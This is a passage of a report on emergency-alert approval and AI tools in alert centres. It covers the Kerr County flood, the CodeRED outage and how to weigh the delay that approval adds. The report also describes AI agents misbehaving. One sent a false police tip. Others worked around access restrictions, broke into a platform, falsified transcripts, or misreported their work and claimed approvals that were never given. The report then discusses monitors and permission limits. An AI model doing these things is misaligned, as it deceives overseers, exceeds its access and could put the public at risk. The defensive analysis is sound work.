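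Many people do not drop, cover and hold on when they receive an earthquake warning. Nakayachi and colleagues surveyed about 750 Japanese residents after two genuine warnings in the summer of 2018. Most had stayed still to brace themselves mentally, not because it was safer. They valued the warning for that reason and expected to respond the same way next time. This is surprising in a country with so much practice, and it suggests that people follow "drop, cover, hold on" much less often than they obey the Israeli sirens. Low compliance also limits what a false alert can do. In Google's survey, 84% of users said they would trust its system more next time, but that trust evidently does not guarantee that they will take cover.

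### What evacuation alerts could borrow

Checking independent sensors against each other could carry over to evacuation alerts fairly easily. A flood system could require a river gauge and a rainfall radar to agree before it proposed an alert, and a fire system could combine cameras with satellites. This would guard against a broken gauge, and against an AI that misread or invented the data from one source. It would not settle whether people should leave, which also depends on the time of day, where they would go, and the state of the roads and bridges.

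Fixed messages could also work, in part, for evacuation orders. An order has to name places and often routes, but an authority could draw its zones and write a list of instructions in advance, including the practical details that Ukrainians found more persuasive than any argument. An intruder or a faulty AI could then choose only from that list. However, a fire may cross the zones in a way nobody planned for, so officials would still need a tool for writing new messages, and that tool would need stronger protection than the list.

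Evacuating for a tsunami is more disruptive than responding to an earthquake warning, as the traffic jam in Ocean Shores showed. People also can't tell within a minute that an evacuation order was false, because someone on a hill who sees no wave may conclude that the wave is late. An authority could give each order an expiry time, but tsunami waves can keep arriving for hours, and people might return to the shore too soon if the order expired by default.

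These differences are reasons not to send evacuation orders automatically, and doing so also has less benefit than it does for earthquake warnings. Waiting thirty seconds for a person's approval makes an earthquake warning useless for people 100 kilometres away, but it makes little difference to a family that needs an hour to pack. Where a flood rises too fast to wait for approval, an authority could let sensors send only a fixed instruction that takes little effort to follow, such as to move away from the river to higher ground nearby, and have a person decide whether to order a town evacuated.

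## When approval delays a real warning: Kerr County, Texas, July 2025

A flood rose fast along the Guadalupe River in Texas in the early hours of 4 July 2025 and killed at least 135 people, most of them in Kerr County. While the water was rising, a volunteer firefighter asked the county's dispatchers to send a phone alert and was told that a supervisor would have to approve it. The alert went out about 40 minutes later. The approval itself seems to have taken only one of those minutes, so the delay is weaker evidence than it looks that approval rules lead to deaths.

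### The warnings, minute by minute

The National Weather Service sent its first phone alert at 1:14 a.m. The alert covered Hunt, a community upriver from Kerrville. The river at Hunt reached flood stage 106 minutes later, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The county could also send its own messages through CodeRED, a commercial service that calls and texts residents who have signed up.

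| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | A federal flash flood warning goes to phones around Hunt |
| About 3:00 | The river at Hunt reaches flood stage |
| 3:35 | A second federal phone alert extends the warning |
| 3:38–3:43 | The Weather Service phones the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office but cannot get through |
| 4:03 | A third federal phone alert declares a flash flood emergency |
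| 4:22 | The firefighter asks for a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it, according to the sheriff |
| 5:01 | The sheriff's office sends it, according to the sheriff |
| 5:10 | The gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.52 feet |
| 5:34 | The first federal phone alert covering Kerrville goes out |

The times for the CodeRED alert come from Sheriff Larry Leitha's testimony to state legislators, as reported in KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025). KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, obtained the dispatch recording and found no record of any CodeRED alert before 5:34. However, city records reported in The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025) support the sheriff. A city official received a CodeRED message about Hunt at 5:02, though it was unclear who had authorised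 it or how many others received it. Kerrville's mayor said his only CodeRED alert arrived at 6:00.

### How much of the delay was approval

If the sheriff's times are right, 38 of the 39 minutes passed after the sergeant approved the alert. The two dispatchers on duty handled 19 calls for help and 168 radio transmissions in those 39 minutes, together almost five a minute. The alert was probably delayed because no one had time to send it.

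The sheriff was describing his own office's conduct, and the recording confirms only the request and the reply, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor". Approval could have taken longer than a minute. Even a delay of the full 39 minutes would not explain why the request came 82 minutes after the river reached flood stage, or more than three hours after the first federal warning.

The 39-minute delay still mattered, because an alert at 4:23 would have reached Hunt 47 minutes before the last gauge reading, instead of 9. It would also have told residents to find higher ground, as the firefighter wanted. The text that the Weather Service sent to phones didn't include that instruction. It called the situation life-threatening and told people not to travel unless they were fleeing a flood or under an evacuation order.

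The absence of officials probably caused more delay than the need for approval did. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that the county judge, who heads emergency management, was away and unaware of the flood. The emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, and no delegate was on watch. The sheriff was also asleep and learned of the flooding at about 4:20 a.m. The county's plan made the fire marshal next in line after the coordinator. It also suggested warning the public and evacuating low-lying areas once a flash flood warning was in force. Under Texas law, only local officials could order an evacuation.

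Officials had also been reluctant to "cry wolf" by ordering people to leave, according to *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems*, an Associated Press report carried by KTBB. Fear of a false alert can therefore hold back a real one even without a formal check. Repeated false alarms are a weaker explanation for the slow response at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp upstream of Hunt, because the state climatologist counted only two flash flood warnings affecting the camp in the summer months between October 2007 and 1 July 2025.

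Other people were hard to reach. It was the middle of the night, mobile coverage was unreliable, and the county had no flood sirens along the river. CodeRED alerts went only to people who had signed up. At 3:33, the Weather Service forecast moderate river flooding in Kerrville, but it does not send that type of warning to phones. The phone alert at 5:34 came only 26 minutes before the river reached flood stage there.

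The best evidence that waiting for permission led to deaths comes from Camp Mystic, where 25 campers, two counselors and the co-executive director died. The camp did not allow phones in the cabins, and its written plan told campers to stay inside and await instructions. The director began an evacuation at about 3:00. The committees found that everyone still had time then to walk to higher ground, but he moved the campers by vehicle, a few cabins at a time, and never used the public-address system. Some counselors led their campers out on their own initiative. Of the 25 campers who died, 24 came from cabins that were still waiting for instructions. An evacuation or alert that needs one person's go-ahead can fail if that person cannot reach everyone in time.

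### What Texas changed

Texas passed three laws in September 2025. One requires towns and counties to install sirens with backup power wherever the state finds that the risk of flash floods warrants them. The other two bar most cabins in floodplains at youth camps and require the camps to have yearly staff training, a weather radio and a public-address system that works without the internet. According to the committees' summaries, none of the three laws requires a county to keep someone on duty who can approve an alert. A bill to set minimum training for emergency coordinators failed (Foxhall, 2026, *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training*).

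The river flooded again in July 2026. Kerr County sent four phone alerts through the federal gateway and Kerrville sent one. The county had sent none that way in 2025. Three of the county's six new sirens sounded. Two people died across the region, but comparing that toll with the one in 2025 would overstate the new system's effect, because the water rose in stages instead of all at once, as a federal hydrologist told The Texas Tribune (2026). The Associated Press found no local phone alerts from Uvalde County, which also flooded badly.

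### When nobody can send an alert

Four months after the 2025 flood, CodeRED itself failed. *CodeRED Emergency Alerts Disrupted Across US After Ransomware Breach* (Constantinescu, 2025) describes an attack on Crisis24, the company behind the service, which thousands of local agencies used. Customers lost access on 10 November, according to *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025), a notice from Beltrami County, Minnesota. The old platform never came back. *Cyberattack disables Onsolve Code Red emergency alert system across St. Louis region* (Dissent, 2025) reports that cities around St. Louis could no longer use it to send tornado warnings.

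The security response made the outage worse. IPAWS disconnected authorities that used CodeRED to write their alerts, so they could not use it to reach the federal channels either. This was a reasonable precaution, since an intruder in the vendor's software might have been able to send alerts in a county's name. Beltrami County fell back on Facebook and its website, which would not wake people at night.

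The Weather Service has its own access to the gateway, so it could still send tornado warnings to phones, but it would not have sent a county's order to leave a particular street. To keep the ability to send such orders, a county needs either a second platform from another supplier, with separate credentials, or an agreement that the state or a neighbouring county will send alerts for it, though both options add another login to protect.

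### When a second check is worth its delay

Each added check lowers the chance of a false alert but raises the chance that a real one goes out late or not at all. An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh these effects. Suppose a county's staff propose 1,000 flood alerts over many years, 20 of them false, and a second check would stop 16 of those 20. If each false alert causes an average of 0.5 serious injuries through car crashes and falls, the check prevents 8.

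The check also delays the 980 genuine alerts. If each minute of delay causes an average of 0.002 serious injuries per alert, the longest delay worth accepting is:

(16 × 0.5) / (980 × 0.002) ≈ 4 minutes

The answer depends heavily on how fast the danger develops. The table keeps the other invented numbers the same.

| Danger | Injuries per alert for each minute of delay | Longest worthwhile delay |
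|---|---|---|
| River that rises over many hours | 0.0002 | 41 minutes |
| Ordinary flood | 0.002 | 4 minutes |
| Flash flood at night | 0.02 | 24 seconds |

An approver who cannot be reached does more harm than a slow one. Suppose staff never reached the approver for one genuine alert in 500, so that about two alerts never went out. If each missing alert led to four injuries, those eight injuries would cancel out the benefit of requiring approval, even if every other approval were instant.

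The reason to check very large alerts more strictly is that they may be wrong more often, because few local dangers threaten a whole county. If 200 of 1,000 county-wide alerts were false and the check stopped 160 of them, a delay of up to 50 minutes would be worthwhile. Size alone does not justify a stricter check. Sending an alert to ten times as many people may multiply both the harm of a false alert and the harm of delaying a real one by ten, which leaves the longest worthwhile delay at four minutes.

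If an AI with access to the alerting platform increased the share of proposed alerts that were false, it would change the calculation in the same way. A longer check would then be justified, provided the approver had a way to spot the false ones.

### Faster ways to approve an alert

An authority can do much of its approving in advance. The Weather Service normally keeps its lowest level of flash flood warning off phones. Because the area floods so easily, the local office had already decided to label all its flash flood warnings at a higher level, so nobody had to debate at 1:14 a.m. whether to wake people. But residents get the same urgent wording for floods of very different severity, which could contribute to alert fatigue.

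Kerr County could have had a similar rule for its own alerts. For example, if the gauge at Hunt passed flood stage during a federal flash flood warning, the dispatcher could send a prepared message telling riverside residents to move to higher ground. A gauge reading can be about 22 minutes old before a new one replaces it, so the rule would have taken effect by about 3:22, an hour before the firefighter's request. That would have been too late for much of Camp Mystic, which is upstream of the gauge, so a rule based on rainfall would have served the camp better. Legislators have shown interest in alerts that go out automatically as a river rises, but a rule agreed in advance keeps a person involved who can notice a broken gauge.

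When no rule covers a decision, a county needs an approver who is on call and awake. A list of backup approvers is only a partial solution, because they are likely to be asleep at the same time, as Kerr County's leaders were. A regional centre with a night shift would be more dependable, though it could face the same queues as Brazil's national centre when several places flood at once.

The county must also decide what happens if nobody answers. Sending the alert anyway protects people from a real flood, but it would also release a false one from an AI or any other intruder whenever the approver was asleep. It makes sense to accept that risk only for alerts that do little harm if they are false. One possible arrangement would be:

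| Alert | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Prepared message to move to higher ground, for a few riverside streets under a federal flood warning | The dispatcher on duty |
| Order to evacuate a town | The dispatcher and an on-call approver, with a deputy if there is no answer within two minutes |
| Alert to a whole county or beyond | The dispatcher and someone in another office, with no release until both agree |

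The firefighter's request for an alert in Hunt would have needed only the dispatcher's approval. An AI with a dispatcher's login could send that kind of alert too, but only while a federal warning was in force, and only to tell people on a few streets to move uphill. The software would also have to limit how many small alerts one account can send, because enough of them would add up to a large one.

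## AI agents and public-safety channels: what happened in 2026

Rules about who may approve an alert have to work even when software does something nobody asked it to do. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases of their own models doing this on real websites, including some run by governments. In one case, a model sent false information to a police force.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

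The Philadelphia Police Department has a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where anyone can submit tips about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the site received a tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages described an unsolved murder and had a tip form.

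The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the website gave no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

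The tip never reached investigators. Police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The published accounts do not explain why it was marked that way, so it is hard to judge how reliably the site would stop another false tip. Anyone can use the form without proving their identity, so it is much easier to access than an alerting platform.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, dates that conversation to 8 October and attributes the wait to a technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Almost nine-tenths of the time between the tip and that conversation passed before anyone at the company noticed what the model had done.

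A false public alert rarely goes unnoticed for long, because thousands of people see it and start phoning. In Hawaii, the officer discovered the mistake within a minute, when the alert reached their phone. But a false message to officials can go unnoticed in a database for months. Emergency staff use incoming reports to decide whether to warn people, so they need ways to check those reports as well as the alerts they send out.

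### Instructions and limits

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive. These rules did not ban submitting forms, so the model had to judge whether an invented murder tip was destructive.

A list of prohibitions fails whenever its writers overlook a harmful action. If a list of permitted actions omits a harmless one, the tool refuses the request and a person has to do the job. That is a minor inconvenience in an alert centre, where the action missing from a list of prohibitions might be releasing an evacuation order.

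Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. The motive matters a great deal to researchers who study AI behaviour, but much less to a detective, who could waste a week looking for the witness either way.

Most of the other cases in the report involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Models gained access to a university's server and to a state agency's data without paying the usual fee. Fortune also describes a model that submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before that step. Persistence is a greater concern for alerting than the Philadelphia tip, because a model could also work around the approval step for an alert in order to finish its task.

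Anthropic says its cases had minimal real-world impact. In a more serious incident in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Sending a public alert is not among the four categories of behaviour in Anthropic's report, so the 2026 incidents are only indirect evidence about alerting. They show that an AI agent can take an official-looking action that nobody wanted. They don't show how often an agent would do this, or whether it could get through the checks on an alerting platform.

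Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It also built a tool that blocked all the disclosed cases when staff tested it on them, though this was a fairly easy test because staff already knew what those cases looked like. The company acknowledged that training a model to behave well is not enough by itself, at least in the short term.

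Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification. Public authorities have a practical reason to agree, since the Philadelphia police learned about the tip only because the company responsible for it told them.

### What AI tools do in alert centres

Emergency agencies already use software to draft and translate warnings, detect hazards and advise staff. Except in earthquake warning, these tools can work without permission to release an alert, so their influence depends on which of their outputs officials accept. Officials need different information to catch mistakes in each task.

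| Task | Possible mistake | What would help an official catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a warning | The text names the wrong area or omits the instruction | The original bulletin and map |
| Translating a warning | The meaning changes in a language the official cannot read | A colleague who speaks it, or phrases that translators have checked in advance |
| Detecting a hazard | The software mistakes a broken gauge for a flood, or misses a real one | A reading from a different kind of sensor |
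| Advising whether to warn | The recommendation rests on old or false information | The evidence itself, and a call to the agency that collected it |

Public rules only partly settle who must approve the output. In the United States, FEMA lets each alerting authority decide how approval works. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they sort emergency calls or prioritize the dispatch of ambulances and fire engines. The Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to override them and to stay alert to automation bias. But its entry on emergency services does not mention public warnings, so a tool that drafts flood alerts may fall outside it.

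### Why a person's approval can fail

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong suggestion or to miss a problem that the machine hasn't pointed out. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated the second effect in students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. When a computer aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

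Experts can also be misled by wrong suggestions from an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans that came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified 20% correctly, the moderately experienced group 25%, and the most experienced group 46%.

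These figures do not transfer directly to alert centres. A radiologist choosing between neighbouring categories has a harder job than an officer checking whether a warning names the right county, and people may take less care in an experiment than at work. As a rough illustration, suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in one draft out of 20, and officials catch these mistakes as often as the radiologists overcame wrong suggestions:

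share of drafts released with a mistake = 0.05 × (1 − share of mistakes caught)

If reviewers caught errors at the least experienced group's rate of 20%, four in every 100 drafts would go out with a serious mistake. At the most experienced group's rate of 46%, about 2.7 would. Human approval would help in both cases, but an authority could not rely on it to stop nearly every error.

All the radiologists could see the scan, but many still followed the wrong suggestion. An approver therefore needs the original evidence, but that may not be enough if the AI's answer appears beside it. It would be better for the duty officer to read the bulletin first and record the danger and the area affected. The software would then show the AI's draft and highlight any differences. This would take longer than clicking "approve", perhaps a minute for a short bulletin, so it would suit a slowly rising river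 better than a flash flood.

An approver who sees only the AI's summary is in a weaker position than the radiologists were. If the tool has confused two rivers with similar names, its summary will probably repeat the mistake in clear, confident prose. The approver has nothing else on the screen to compare it with, and so can check the wording but not whether there is a flood.

An AI's account of its own work can also be false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software, and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent reported converting a set of tests when it had deleted a test it could not convert. In other sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The rate might be quite different for emergency warnings,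 which are much shorter than a software project. But an alerting platform should record an approval only from the approver's own login and ignore any statement by the AI that someone has approved the draft.

Authorities could use the monthly practice messages that FEMA requires to measure how well their approvers catch errors. A supervisor could sometimes put a deliberate mistake in the draft, such as a wrong street or a missing instruction, and count how often approvers caught it. If they missed half of these mistakes, the authority would know that it needed a different procedure before a real emergency.

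### Limiting what an AI tool can do

The guidance on AI permissions comes largely from software security. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of the main risks for applications built on language models. In its example, someone connects an assistant to a mailbox to summarise incoming mail, but the connection also lets it send messages. OWASP suggests using a connection that can only read mail, giving the account read-only permission, and having a person review and send each message.

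The equivalent in an alert centre is draft-only access. The tool can write and save a warning, but its account can't release it. OWASP also advises developers to have the receiving system, not the language model, decide whether an action is allowed. An instruction not to send alerts depends on the model following it. If the gateway gives the tool's account no permission to send, the model can't issue an alert unless it obtains another login.

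It is important to keep staff logins away from an AI assistant. If an officer lets the assistant work inside an open session, it can do everything the officer can, including release alerts. A separate account for the assistant avoids this, and staff can suspend that account without locking out the person who has to send the next warning. The separation fails if the officer's password or an approver's one-time code is stored where the assistant can read it.

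Logs record what each account did and when, which helps investigators establish how a false alert came about. An authority should keep them where the AI cannot write to them, because the OpenAI agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip, which suggests that someone must also read the logs or have software flag unusual entries.

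If a drafting account tried to release a message, an alerting platform could also block the action before it ran, end the task and alert staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that does this in the company's own tests when it flags a model trying to escape the testing environment. The platform's check should produce few false alarms, because a draft-only tool has no legitimate reason to try to release a message.

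Cancellation needs similar protection. If a tool can write a false alert and also block its withdrawal, staff could spend a long time regaining control, so they should be able to send a correction from a separate login, preferably on a different computer. The AI should not have permission to send cancellations either, because a false all-clear during a real flood could bring people home while the water was still rising, which might do more harm than a false alert.

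None of these limits requires an extra approver, so most of them add no delay to a real warning. The burden falls mainly on the supplier, which has to build them, and on small counties, which have to manage another account.

### Whether access or capability matters more

People who worry about capable AI point out that it can write faster than any official, act in many places at once and tailor what it writes to its readers. Sceptics reply that these abilities do not matter without access to an alerting platform. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, took a similar view, telling Fortune (2026) that safety increasingly depends on governing what authorities an AI holds and which actions require approval.

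The sceptics have strong evidence on messages to the public. Whoever used the two Brazilian accounts woke people in several of the country's largest cities with little more than the word "misanthropy", which required no intelligence. Tailoring adds little to a phone alert because cell broadcast sends the same short text to every phone in the area. In the Ukrainian survey experiment, persuasive wording did no better than a plain evacuation notice.

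Their argument is weaker if a more capable AI is also better at gaining access. Anthropic's models reached servers and data they were not meant to reach, and the OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That forecast concerns test environments at AI companies, which have many agents and a lot of computing power. An alerting platform with a few dozen users and a short list of permitted actions should be easier to defend. However, the Brazilian accounts and the American stations with default passwords show that authorities often neglect simple precautions.

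An AI's capability matters most when it advises an official, because an adviser needs no access to the alert platform. It has to convince only one person, can answer that person's doubts, and may know more about river levels than anyone else present. People have followed chatbots and robots they said they did not trust, so an official's scepticism offers limited protection.

Widespread use of one AI model creates a risk even when no AI misbehaves. If hundreds of authorities use a drafting tool based on the same model, a confusing bulletin could lead it to make the same mistake for all of them in the same hour. Officials in different counties who read the bulletin themselves may interpret it differently, and some may get it right. The CodeRED outage showed that many authorities already depend on a single supplier. A state could reduce the risk by having its own warning centre use a different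 tool, or none, when it checks its counties' alerts.

Speed is easier to control than the quality of advice, because limits on the area alerts cover and the number sent apply however quickly requests arrive. These limits also work against a person with a stolen password, so an authority can justify paying for them without first predicting how capable AI will become.
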